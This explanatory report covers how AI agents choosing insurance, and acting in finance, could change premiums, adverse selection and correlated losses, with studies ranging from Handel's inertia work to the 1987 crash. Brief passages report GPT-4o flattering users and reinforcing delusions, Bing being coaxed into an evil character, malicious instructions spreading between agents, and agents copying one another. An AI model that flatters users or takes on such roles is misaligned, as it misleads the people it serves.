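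News about people's risk does no harm if they already have cover when it arrives. The long-term care policies that Finkelstein and McGarry studied protected people from such news because the insurer had to renew them for life at a premium fixed in advance. A policy that the insurer reprices each year protects people against this year's bills but not against news that next year's bills will be high. A loyal agent might therefore advise its principal to buy long-lasting cover before she takes a genetic test.

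Information also has value when people can act on it. *The Two Faces of Information* models how public information helps people prepare for a shock but makes the shock harder to insure against. If early treatment costs 5,000 and cuts the cost of the illness from 100,000 to 40,000, the test saves the group 55,000, which is more than the 40,000 the group loses by going without insurance. The group would do better still by buying the insurance first and taking the test afterwards.

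### Why a good prevention programme can be bad for business

If AI lets an insurer predict who is likely to fall ill, the insurer might use the predictions to keep people well. Chan (2026), in *Risk Design*, asks when insurers will do this. Preventing illness saves an insurer money, but the plan that prevents it best may also appeal most to people who are likely to fall ill.

Suppose an insurer charges everyone 2,000 and has 100 diabetic customers, who cost 3,000 each. A programme that costs 300 a head would reduce their claims by 500 each, saving the insurer 20,000 in total. If 30 more diabetics hear about it and switch to this insurer, each of them costs 2,800 and pays 2,000. The insurer loses 24,000 on the newcomers, which is more than the programme saves, so it is better off without the programme. Personal agents could make such losses more common, because an agent for someone with diabetes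 would look for this kind of plan.

Chan calls the result a risk-design trilemma. Competing insurers may have to weaken prevention, stop offering separate plans for different risks, or subsidise the enrolment of high-risk people. Selection discourages insurers from offering prevention only when high-risk customers value it more than others do. It gives them no reason to hold back a programme that lowers claims but appeals equally to everyone, such as one that catches billing errors or reduces hospital infections.

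Chan also finds that broader cover can increase prevention, because an insurer that pays more of the bills keeps more of the savings. If patients cannot buy the missing services themselves, selection changes who pays and also leaves society with more preventable illness. Dora and Emil's loss was different, because their medical bills were the same with or without insurance.

### When the insurer is the cautious one

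An AI agent can also act for an insurer, whose caution can leave households without cover. Suppose a company insures 1,000 homes in one valley, each worth 100,000, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fire destroys them all. Its expected cost is 1 million a year, so if it collects 1.1 million in premiums, a risk-neutral agent would advise it to keep insuring the valley. But the risks are correlated, meaning that the losses tend to happen together, so insuring more homes there would not make the total more predictable. After a fire the company would owe 100 million, and if it had reserves of 50 million, it would go bankrupt. An agent that shared its owners' caution would therefore advise it to stop insuring the valley.

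Households that no ordinary company will cover can turn to an insurer of last resort. In California this is the FAIR Plan, an association that all of the state's property insurers must join. State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new applications in May 2023. In March 2024 it said it would not renew about 72,000 policies, including 42,000 on commercial apartments. The FAIR Plan had nearly 452,000 home policies in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020. By autumn 2025 it had more than 600,000.

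The FAIR Plan's policies mainly cover fire, so many households have to buy a second policy for theft or water damage. Some of the risk also came back to the insurers that had dropped it. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the plan ran short of money and collected $1 billion from its member insurers, which could ask to recover half of that from their own customers. Homeowners far from any forest could therefore end up paying for houses that their insurer had declined to cover.

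The insurers withdrew only partly out of caution. Rebuilding had become more expensive, and state rules limited how quickly they could raise premiums, so some policies probably lost money on average, which would have led a risk-neutral company to withdraw too. The withdrawals began before AI agents were in wide use, so they show what happens when insurers retreat from a risk, but not how AI agents affect that retreat.

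Besides refusing cover, an insurer can reduce its losses by making the danger smaller. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways to do this, such as requiring customers to take precautions and paying for safety research. In the valley, clearing dry brush might cost 200 a home and halve the chance of a fire, which would save 500 a home on average. But a fire would still cost 100 million, so a company with 50 million in reserve might leave anyway.

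## What happened when people were helped to choose insurance better?

Dora overpaid for years because she renewed without checking the price. Economists call this inertia, or staying with last year's plan when another would now suit better. It is common in health insurance. In California's state-run market, nearly 80% of people who renew keep the same plan. Fewer than 10% of older Americans with Medicare drug plans switch plans in a given year.

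A diligent agent would compare every plan every year, so it would remove most inertia. There is not yet a market where everyone has such an agent, but economists have used records of real choices to estimate how premiums and cover would change if inertia shrank or vanished. Others have studied software that recommends plans. The estimates differ even on whether people would be better or worse off overall.

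### An employer that made everyone choose

In *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (2011; journal version 2013), Handel studied a large American employer that one year required its employees to actively choose a health plan. In later years, employees who did nothing stayed in the plan they had. Using records of their choices and medical claims, Handel could compare what employees picked when they had to choose with what they did after prices had changed and they could keep their plan by doing nothing.

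The average employee would switch to an equally good plan only if it cost about $2,032 less per year.

Handel then simulated a policy that cut inertia by three-quarters, for example by telling people which plan would suit them. When he held prices fixed, people chose better and welfare rose by $105 per person. When he let each plan's price follow the costs of the people in it, the same policy worsened adverse selection and welfare fell by 7.7%, which doubled the loss that adverse selection was already causing.

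The policy made people equally willing to switch in both simulations, which differed only in how prices responded. A trial that gave AI insurance agents to a few hundred employees of a large company would probably find only the gain, because so few people can't change the price much.

### When better information helps and when it hurts

Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2018), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, published in a journal the following year, worked out when helping people choose does good. They split what a person is willing to pay for cover, w, into three parts:

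w = s + c + f

Here c is what the person will cost the insurer, s is what the cover is worth to the person beyond that cost, and f is the effect of a mistake, such as misunderstanding what a plan covers. A person buys if w is at least the price, but the cover does good overall only if s is positive. A perfect adviser would set f to zero.

Two invented markets show how this can go either way. In both, the price is the average cost of the people who buy.

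| Market | Person | Cost (c) | Surplus (s) | Mistake (f) | Would pay now | Would pay with an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Greta | 1,000 | 100 | +1,500 | 2,600 | 1,100 |
| First | Hugo | 3,000 | 100 | 0 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Second | Iris | 2,000 | 500 | −600 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| Second | Jack | 2,000 | −300 | +400 | 2,100 | 1,700 |

In the first market, Greta and Hugo both buy at 2,000, and the total surplus is 200. An adviser shows Greta that she is overpaying, so she leaves. Hugo's price rises to 3,000, and the total surplus falls to 100. In the second market, Jack buys a plan that is worth less to him than it costs to provide, perhaps because it excludes his doctors, while Iris, who values the plan above its cost, goes without. After advice, Iris buys the plan and Jack doesn't. The price stays at 2,000, and the total surplus rises from −300 to 500.

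Apart from their mistakes, Greta and Hugo differ only in cost, whereas Iris and Jack differ only in how well the plan suits them. Handel and colleagues show that, in general, advice does more good when surplus is large and varies a lot between people, and more harm when costs vary a lot. The direction of the mistakes also matters, because if they lead people to buy more cover on average, removing them works like a tax on insurance in a market where adverse selection already leaves people with too little.

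Handel and colleagues then measured all three parts at one large firm. They linked the choices and claims of more than 35,000 employees to a survey of what people understood about their plans. Mistakes added an average of $1,787 to what employees would pay for the more generous plan, with a standard deviation of $1,304. Costs were high and varied widely, while the extra protection was worth little to most people. These results suggested that advice would do harm.

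In a simulation, helping employees choose insurance better nearly destroyed the market for generous cover. The share of employees in the generous plan fell from about 85% to 9%, although the extra protection was worth more to every employee than it cost to provide. The market produced only 15% of the surplus it could have produced.

They also simulated risk adjustment, in which insurers with healthier customers compensate those with sicker ones. These were the shares of employees with generous cover:

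| Risk adjustment | Mistakes remain | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 9.1% |
| Half effective | 87.1% | 51.6% |
| Fully effective | 88.5% | 63.5% |

Risk adjustment made little difference while people chose badly, because their mistakes already kept healthier and sicker people insured together, but it made a large difference once they chose well. Welfare with perfect choices and full risk adjustment was still slightly lower than at the start, though fewer people were wasting large sums on the wrong plan.

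### Cheaper premiums in California

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, led to exchanges where people without cover from an employer or the government can buy subsidised private plans. In *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky (2021) used nearly ten million plan choices from California's exchange between 2014 and 2018. They estimated that the average customer behaved as if switching cost them $2,324 a year, or 44% of the average premium.

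Four insurers had about 89% of the customers, so inertia also affected prices, an effect that Handel's employer study did not include. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, who each cost it 400 and pay 450, so its profit is 5,000. If inertia is strong, raising the price to 500 might drive away only 10 of them, and the profit rises to 9,000. If every customer has an agent, the same increase might drive away 60 and cut the profit to 4,000. The insurer therefore keeps the price at 450, so each agent's readiness to switch insurers also lowers the price for people it doesn't serve, including those who would never have switched.

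Saltzman and colleagues removed inertia from their model and recalculated the premiums that would maximise each insurer's profit. Average premiums fell by 13.2%, or $58 a month according to NBER's *Buyer Inertia and the Cost of Health Insurance*. Almost all of the fall came from insurers cutting prices rather than from people moving to other plans.

Welfare rose by $902 per person a year. Consumers gained $488 and insurers lost $221 in profit. The government saved $489, mostly because exchange subsidies rise and fall with premiums. The researchers counted each dollar of government savings as $1.30, because raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy more than a dollar. The total is 488 − 221 + 1.3 × 489, or about 902.

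They repeated the exercise without risk adjustment, without market power (so that each plan's premium only covered its costs), and without either:

| Setting | Change in average premium | Consumers | Insurers' profit | Government savings | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's actual rules | −13.2% | +$488 | −$221 | +$489 | +$902 |
| No risk adjustment | −10.9% | +$408 | −$146 | +$305 | +$658 |
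| No market power | −0.9% | +$472 | $0 | +$58 | +$547 |
| Neither | −2.9% | +$419 | $0 | −$130 | +$250 |

Selection did get worse. The exchange sorts plans into tiers from bronze, which covers the least, to platinum, which covers the most. In the setting without market power, sicker people moving between tiers raised platinum premiums by $15 a month with risk adjustment and $67 without it. But people also moved to cheaper plans within the platinum tier, which lowered the average platinum premium by more than selection raised it.

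Removing risk adjustment had already cut the combined share of gold and platinum plans from 10% to 1% before the researchers removed inertia. Hardly anyone still had generous cover, so better choices could do little further damage to it. The $658 gain without risk adjustment therefore does not mean that selection is harmless.

The $902 figure also assumes that people who dropped their insurance had judged correctly what cover was worth to them. Enrolment fell by 3.1% under the actual rules, and if people underestimate how much insurance protects their health, the true gain is smaller. The model also leaves out insurers that quit the market or that attract new customers with a low price and raise it later. New customers in California did pay less than those who renewed, and insurers would have less reason to offer that discount if everyone had an agent.

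### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of inertia cannot explain why Handel found a loss and Saltzman and colleagues found a gain, because their estimates of it are close, at $2,032 and $2,324. Market power and risk adjustment explain much of the gap, since without them the gain in California shrinks from $902 to $250. They do not explain the opposite sign by themselves, because $250 is still a gain.

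The extra weight on government spending doesn't explain it either. In the setting with neither market power nor risk adjustment, the government spends $130 more per person, so the weight makes the gain smaller.

One possible explanation is the range of plans. Californians could often switch to a cheaper insurer and keep the same level of cover, which saves money without leaving the generous tiers with sicker members. Employers usually offer only a few plans. If those plans differ mainly in how much of the bill they pay, most switches will also sort people by health.

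Subsidies may also matter. Nearly 90% of the exchange's customers received one, and it rose with the price of a benchmark plan, so taxpayers bore much of any general price increase. When Saltzman and colleagues fixed the subsidies in dollars but kept market power and risk adjustment, the gain from removing inertia fell from $902 to $532. They did not report a case with fixed subsidies but no market power or risk adjustment, which might have been closer to an employer's plan.

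The people were different too. Half of the Californians had incomes below twice the official poverty line, and they could leave the exchange altogether. The condition that Handel and colleagues derived would predict better results in California if people's costs there varied less, relative to differences in which plan suited them, than they did among the employees Handel studied. Nobody has tested this by applying the same pricing rules to both groups.

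The results also depend on whether inertia is a mistake. Saltzman and colleagues assumed that people stayed put only because they weren't paying attention. But changing plans can take real effort or mean losing a trusted doctor. If all of the estimated $2,324 reflected such real costs, removing inertia would lower welfare by $204 under California's actual rules and by $709 without market power or risk adjustment. Without market power or risk adjustment, removing inertia starts to lower welfare once real costs make up about a quarter of that estimate, compared with more than 81% under the actual rules.

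An agent that compares plans and fills in the forms would remove some of the real effort of switching, though it could not make a new plan cover the person's current doctor. In California, differences in which doctors plans cover seem to be a small part of the problem. When the researchers removed all the inertia except the part caused by plans having different doctors and hospitals, the gain was still $871.

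In a third market, Medicare drug plans, Maria Polyakova (2016) estimated switching costs of $400 to $600 a year, much lower than in the other two, perhaps because these plans cover only prescriptions. Handel and colleagues cite her work as an example of better choices raising welfare. Inertia preserves people's initial choices, and Polyakova found that in this market it helped to keep sicker people concentrated in the more generous plans. Removing inertia can therefore weaken adverse selection if those initial choices had already concentrated sicker people in generous plans.

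### An AI tool for Medicare brokers

All of these welfare figures come from simulations. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2021), in *Managing Intelligence*, studied real advisers who were given an AI tool. A large private marketplace for retired workers employed about 800 brokers, who helped customers choose among Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare cover. For the 2017 plan year, the marketplace updated the brokers' software with a tool that predicted each customer's medical spending and scored the available plans. All four researchers own stakes in Picwell, the company that made the tool.

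In 2015, before the marketplace integrated the tool, the average customer chose a plan that cost $1,260 a year more than the cheapest one for that person, counting the premium and the expected bills. The brokers' advice had not prevented this. Customers responded six to seven times as strongly to a dollar of premium as to a dollar of expected bills.

By 2017, the two had almost equal weight in choices, which was worth an average of $278 a year to each customer. The brokers who had been worst in 2015 improved most, by $354 per customer, while the best fifth did not improve. Calls also got shorter, by about 11 minutes on average. Customers seemed happier with the plans the tool favoured. Of those who took its top choice, 3.2% switched the next year, compared with 8.4% of those in the lowest-rated group.

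The marketplace assigned customers to brokers at random, but it gave every broker the tool. The $278 therefore comes from comparing two years, after adjusting for changes in the plans on offer, and something else could have improved choices between those years. Gruber and colleagues found no general move towards better-suited plans among other customers in the same areas, which makes another cause less likely.

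The researchers also found signs of worse selection. In 2015, healthy and sick customers chose plans with similar premiums, but in 2017, customers with higher expected costs tended to choose plans with higher premiums. The change was especially clear among the healthiest tenth, who had been more likely than others to buy expensive plans and became much less likely to do so. The link between customers' health and the share of bills their plans paid also grew, but it remained weak.

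Gruber and colleagues did not estimate how much harm this did. Medicare Advantage has strong risk adjustment, and the marketplace's customers were too small a share of any county's enrolment to have much effect on prices there. Their position was therefore much like that of the employees in Handel's first simulation, who chose better while prices stayed fixed. About 22 million people had Medicare Advantage plans in 2019, and we can't tell from the study what would happen to premiums if all of them used such a tool.

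### Who takes the advice

An adviser's effect on an insurance pool also depends on who uses the adviser. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, ran a randomised trial with older patients of a Californian medical group who were choosing Medicare drug plans for 2017. A control group got a reminder of the deadline and links to public information. A second group could use software that estimated what each plan would cost them. A third group got the same software, but their version also scored each plan and recommended the three best.

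Access to the version with recommendations raised the share of people who switched plans by 10 percentage points, or 36%, which implies a rise from about 28% to 38%. The version without recommendations had a somewhat smaller effect. Each score was a weighted average of plan features that the software already showed both groups, so the scores added no new facts about the plans. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that the recommendations changed how much people thought those features should matter to them.

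This gives the designer of the score some influence over a user's attitude to risk. If the score puts too little weight on protection against large bills, a cautious person may come to accept that weighting and buy less cover than she would otherwise have chosen.

The people whose choices the software was predicted to change most were the least likely to sign up for the trial. Bundorf and colleagues could make this prediction from the trial's results because they had data on everyone they invited. Among those who did sign up, people who went on to use the software would have been at least 7 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who didn't, even without its help. The software also tended to have larger effects on people of lower socio-economic status.

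If AI agents for choosing insurance spread in the same way, their first users will be people who already shop around, and the agents will barely change who is in each pool. The larger change would come when an employer or a phone maker switched an agent on for everyone. The effect on premiums could therefore look smaller at first than it would eventually be.

Help can also bring healthier people into a pool. Domurat, Menashe and Yin (2021) varied the letters sent to 87,000 households eligible for California's exchange. Reminders of the deadline raised enrolment by 1.3 percentage points, or 16%, and the people who joined lowered the average spending risk of those insured. Someone who expects large medical bills will usually sign up even if it is a nuisance, while a healthy person may not bother. A diligent agent would make signing up easy, which could lower everyone's premiums, but it would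 also check each year whether cover is still worth buying, which could raise them.

### Language models that choose plans

People can already ask a chatbot to help them choose insurance. EMARKETER's *Insurance shopping moves inside ChatGPT* describes a ChatGPT app from the credit bureau Experian that compares estimated car insurance rates from more than 37 companies.

Research on language models in health insurance has mostly tested whether they give the right answer. Mainali and colleagues' experiment with Alex, Brie and Chad measured how often a model picked the plan that suited an invented person's risk tolerance. *The Potential of Generative AI to Support Medicare Decision Making* (Charness, Boot and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of how accurately and reliably digital assistants answer questions about Medicare.

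AI tools still make mistakes about insurance. *Can AI help you shop for health insurance* describes a test in which a user told Google's AI that she was single, lived in Colorado and earned $21,000 a year. It replied that she was very likely to qualify for a subsidy on the exchange. Someone in her position does not qualify, because she can get Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

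None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, measures how premiums or the make-up of an insurance pool change when many people let a language model choose their plan. The Picwell tool is the closest real case, but it was not a language model, and it reached customers through human brokers.

Economists have begun to study how sellers of other products respond to AI buyers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) finds that letting an AI compare products removes one source of poor choices, but the effect on welfare depends on how firms change their prices. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) makes a similar point using a simulated subscription market in which sellers can tailor prices and descriptions to the AI buyer. Its evidence is clearer for fixed seller strategies than for adaptive ones. Insurers could respond in these ways too, and their costs would also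 change with the health of the people the agents sent them.

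## What happens when many agents take the same precaution at once?

The insurer in the fire-prone valley could go bankrupt in a day despite having 1,000 customers, because one fire would destroy every house. Much weaker links between losses can also cause trouble. AI agents may strengthen such links when many of them run on the same model or react to the same news, even if each agent gives its own principal the protection she wanted.

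### Why a bigger pool may not help

How much pooling reduces an insurer's uncertainty depends on the correlation between customers' losses, r, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If there are n customers, each one's loss has standard deviation s, and every pair of losses has correlation r, then

variance of the average loss = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The first term comes from each customer's own uncertainty and shrinks as the pool grows. The second comes from correlations between pairs of customers. A pool of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, so even small correlations add up.

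If s is 1,000, the average loss has these standard deviations:

| Customers | No correlation | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 141 | 244 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 224 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 224 |

With a correlation of 0.05, adding 990,000 customers to a pool of 10,000 barely reduces the standard deviation, which never falls below s√r, or about 224.

Suppose an insurer with 10,000 customers wants reserves of two standard deviations above its expected claims. It needs 20 per customer if the losses are independent and about 450 if the correlation between them is 0.05. Customers pay for those reserves through their premiums, so if agents' choices raise the correlation, cover becomes more expensive for everyone, although no customer's own risk has changed.

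### What AI agents have in common

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of business deployments of AI depend on models from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI. A flaw in one of these companies' models could affect thousands of businesses. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions.

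Agents also share other things that can fail. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on, and many agents connect to outside services through the same few tools. A malicious instruction could spread from one agent to another. A single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something their agents were already doing.

Some features of the industry weaken these links. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several model families with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. Companies also rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could hit nearly all agents at once, but none has yet caused a major loss.

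Models differ less in their default attitudes to risk than people do, so the same bad news may lead many agents to take the same precaution at once, even if every agent is flawless. If that precaution is to sell something, each sale lowers the price and gives the other agents another reason to sell.

### A rule for selling when prices fall

Something like this happened in 1987. Pension funds and other large investors were paying for a service called portfolio insurance, which involved no insurer despite its name. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, explained that computer models calculated how to split a fund between shares and cash at each level of the market, with less in shares as prices fell.

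A simplified version of such a rule shows how it worked. Suppose a fund worth 100 must never fall below 80. The rule is to hold shares worth three times the gap between the fund's value and 80, so the fund starts with 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth 54 and the fund 94. The gap is now 14, so the fund should hold only 42 in shares, and it sells 12. If prices fall by another 10%, the fund loses 4.2 instead of the 6 it lost the first time, and it sells another 8.4.

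Each sale protects the fund from the next fall, which is what a cautious client wants. But the rule works only if somebody will buy the shares at close to the current price. Nobody had promised to buy them in the way an ordinary insurer promises to pay for a loss.

The service also encouraged clients to take more risk. The task force found that pension funds using it typically bought more shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. A week before the crash, a *Wall Street Journal* article cited concerns that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout (quoted in Carlson, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, 2006).

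### The crash of 19 October 1987

Share prices first fell for ordinary reasons. On Wednesday 14 October, the American government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, and interest rates rose. Members of a congressional committee also proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers, which lowered the share prices of likely targets. By Friday evening, the S&P 500 index of large American companies had fallen more than 9% in a week.

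Portfolio insurers had not yet sold as much as their formulas required. Other traders guessed that the insurers had more to sell, and some sold on Friday to get ahead of them, which pushed prices down further.

Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, rather than the shares themselves, because futures were cheaper and quicker to trade. When heavy selling on Monday morning made futures cheaper than the shares in the index, traders known as index arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares to profit from the gap. Their trades passed the selling on to the stock market.

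Prices recovered for about an hour from 11 a.m., until the insurers' sales overwhelmed the rally. Between 11.40 a.m. and 2 p.m. they sold futures worth about $1.3 billion and shares worth about $900 million. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell almost 9% in that time. One client of the service sold shares in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each.

After 2 p.m., delays in the stock exchange's order system made arbitrage risky, so some arbitrageurs stopped buying futures. Futures prices dropped far below share prices, which made shares look expensive and drove away share buyers too. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and ended the day down 508 points, or 22.6%.

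The insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion that day, more than 40% of the volume excluding market makers (the traders who stand ready to buy and sell all day). Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. Together, these sales made up about 15% of the $41 billion traded in both markets. They were still only a small fraction of what the insurers' formulas required, which the task force estimated at $20 billion to $30 billion over several days. Each fund had assumed that it could sell quickly in a falling market. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity", because all the funds would need buyers at the same time.

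People who had never used portfolio insurance bore some of the cost. Orders for 396 million shares flooded the system that handled most small investors' trades. Many of those trades went through late and at unexpected prices, though some of the investors gained from the delay. Carlson describes how brokers closed the positions of small options investors who could not provide more collateral, which probably added to the selling.

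### How much did portfolio insurance explain?

Many people came to accept what *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls the cascade theory. According to this theory, selling by portfolio insurers pushed futures prices down, arbitrage carried the fall into the stock market, and the lower share prices led the insurers to sell more.

Regulators and exchanges disagreed at the time about portfolio insurance's role in the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, thought it had done damage in several ways. For example, other investors couldn't tell how much more selling the formulas would require, which may have put them off buying. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures traded, agreed that the strategy contributed a great deal of selling but said it could not by itself explain so large a crash. The acting head of the Commodity Futures Trading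 Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, said the trading records did not fit the cascade theory.

The different estimates of the insurers' share of trading are similar when measured the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash* gave a range of 12% to 24% of all futures volume, about half the task force's figure of more than 40%. But the task force's figure left out market makers' trades. Its own count for all trading was 34,500 contracts sold by portfolio insurers out of 162,000, or 21%, which is within the CFTC's range. The dispute was therefore mostly about how the insurers' sales affected everybody else.

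Tuesday's trading offers a rough test of the cascade theory. The futures exchange suspended trading at 12.15 p.m., which cut most portfolio insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed soon after 1 p.m., the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This fits the theory, but the suspension also removed the futures prices that had been frightening other investors, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the insurers' sales.

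Other evidence suggests that a large fall could have happened without formula-driven selling. Mutual funds sold heavily because their customers were withdrawing money. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash, and many told him they had reacted more to the falling prices than to any particular news. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash faster and deeper, but nobody has settled by how much.

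### Risk limits that work for one firm

An ordinary limit on risk can draw a firm into a cascade, just as a formula like portfolio insurance can. Suppose a bank limits the standard deviation of the daily change in its investments' value to 1 million. If prices typically move by 1% a day, it can hold 100 million of investments. If they start to move by 2%, it can hold only 50 million and must sell the rest.

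One bank can sell to stay within its limit without affecting the market much, but 100 banks with the same limit must sell 5 billion together. If their sales make prices move by 2.5% a day, each bank's limit falls to 40 million, and they have to sell another billion in total. In quiet times the same rule lets every bank buy more, so they hold the most when trouble starts.

The economists Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, because the danger comes from the reactions of people in the market as well as from outside events. With co-authors, they showed that limits that make sense for one firm can amplify a fall in prices when every firm obeys them.

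The size of the effect depends on how many firms follow the rule. Suppose that each 1% fall sets off sales that lower prices by a further k%. Those sales set off more sales, and the total fall is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) per cent

If k rises in proportion to the share of investors who follow the rule, the total might look like this:

| Share of investors following the rule | k | Total fall after an initial 1% |
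|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 5% |

At 50%, k reaches 1, and prices keep falling until someone who doesn't follow the rule buys. A trial of cautious trading agents with 10% of investors would show a small effect and give little warning of what happens at 40%.

Variety in attitudes to risk reduces k, because a bolder investor may buy what a cautious one is selling. Agents with similar defaults would remove some of this variety, so fitting each agent to its user could make markets steadier than giving everyone the same moderately cautious agent. This would not help if most users were cautious in the same way, as the clients of portfolio insurance were.

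### Bank runs, herding and AI agents

Bank deposits show how speed and similarity could matter. Suppose a sound bank has 1,000 depositors with 100 each. It keeps 20,000 in cash and has lent out 80,000, but would get only 40,000 for those loans if it had to sell them quickly. It can therefore repay up to 600 depositors at short notice.

A rumour says the bank is in trouble. Moving her money costs a depositor 1 in lost interest, and leaving it in a bank that fails costs her 100. Her agent should therefore move the money if it thinks the chance of failure is above about 1%. (Deposit insurance removes this reason to leave, up to its limit.)

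If people decide for themselves, some never hear the rumour, some think the chance is tiny, and perhaps 150 withdraw. The bank pays them from its cash, so inertia protects the group, as it does in health insurance. But if 1,000 agents running on the same model read the rumour in the same minute and all put the chance of failure at 2%, they all withdraw. Each agent applies a sensible threshold, but together they make the bank's failure certain. The first 600 depositors get their money and the other 400 get nothing.

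In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) lists "agent bank runs" as a possible result of many financial agents withdrawing money at once, but describes such large-scale risks as mostly theoretical so far. However, agents are gaining the means to cause a bank run. Stein studied 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that were for tools that let an agent change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads don't show how often agents ran the tools.

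Most of these tools support moderately important work, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. British financial authorities took part in a trial that used Stein's method to track these transaction tools. Such monitoring could show how many agents can move money, but not whether they would all move it at the same time.

Experiments give some reason to expect agents to influence one another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language-model agents changed their choices to match those of other agents when they were unsure and the others seemed confident. It also cites a study in which groups of interacting agents developed strong shared biases that none of the agents had individually. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed those biases. These were small simulations with no real savings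 at stake, and an agent that copied others in them might behave differently in a market.

The examples outside the laboratory are minor. In early 2023, people coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made it easier to get it to play the character again. Trout and colleagues use this case to show that feedback can arise without anyone planning it. They report that no such episode among AI systems has lasted long or caused catastrophic losses.

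A future cascade could be harder to foresee than the one in 1987. Portfolio insurers followed formulas, so somebody with access to all of them could have added up how much they would sell after a 10% fall. A language model has no such formula to inspect, so the only way to estimate how a million agents would react is to test them on a simulated fall, and the result could change with the next version of the model.

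### Why insurers are avoiding losses from AI agents

Insurers already worry about many AI failures happening at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand such losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. A thousand losses of $400 million would total $400 billion. The global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

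Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. The American insurer WR Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims linked to any use of AI, even if AI was only a minor part of the product. AIG, another large insurer, asked regulators for permission to use exclusions but said it had no immediate plans to use them. It told regulators in Illinois that claims involving generative AI would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

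In January 2026, standard wording for such exclusions became available to American insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions for businesses' general liability policies, which pay when a business harms somebody else. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel that arise from generative AI. Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, and by August more were asking regulators for permission to do so. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered.

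Cyber insurers have been less drastic. Claims Journal reported in August 2026 that most were clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Some were discussing narrower exclusions for losses from a single model's failure that harmed many organisations at once, and for losses from a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed. The second kind of loss might not count as a cyber incident, and it could include harm to others by an agent that faithfully served its principal's attitude to risk.

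Many policies still don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimated that, as of March 2026, such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers haven't priced that risk, and they can't easily see how much of it depends on the same model. Businesses can't be sure a claim would succeed. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that insurers disagree over coverage and have no clear standard.

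A smaller group of companies now sells insurance specifically for AI. Armilla AI, AXA XL and a unit of the reinsurer Munich Re cover risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. A start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

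The new policies pay at most about $50 million, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. Insurers also limit their exposure by excluding large outages at the companies that supply the models. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from faults in those models too, for now. The reason follows from the correlation formula, since adding more customers would not spread these losses. But a business with such a policy is still uninsured against the failure that would hit its competitors and suppliers on the same day.

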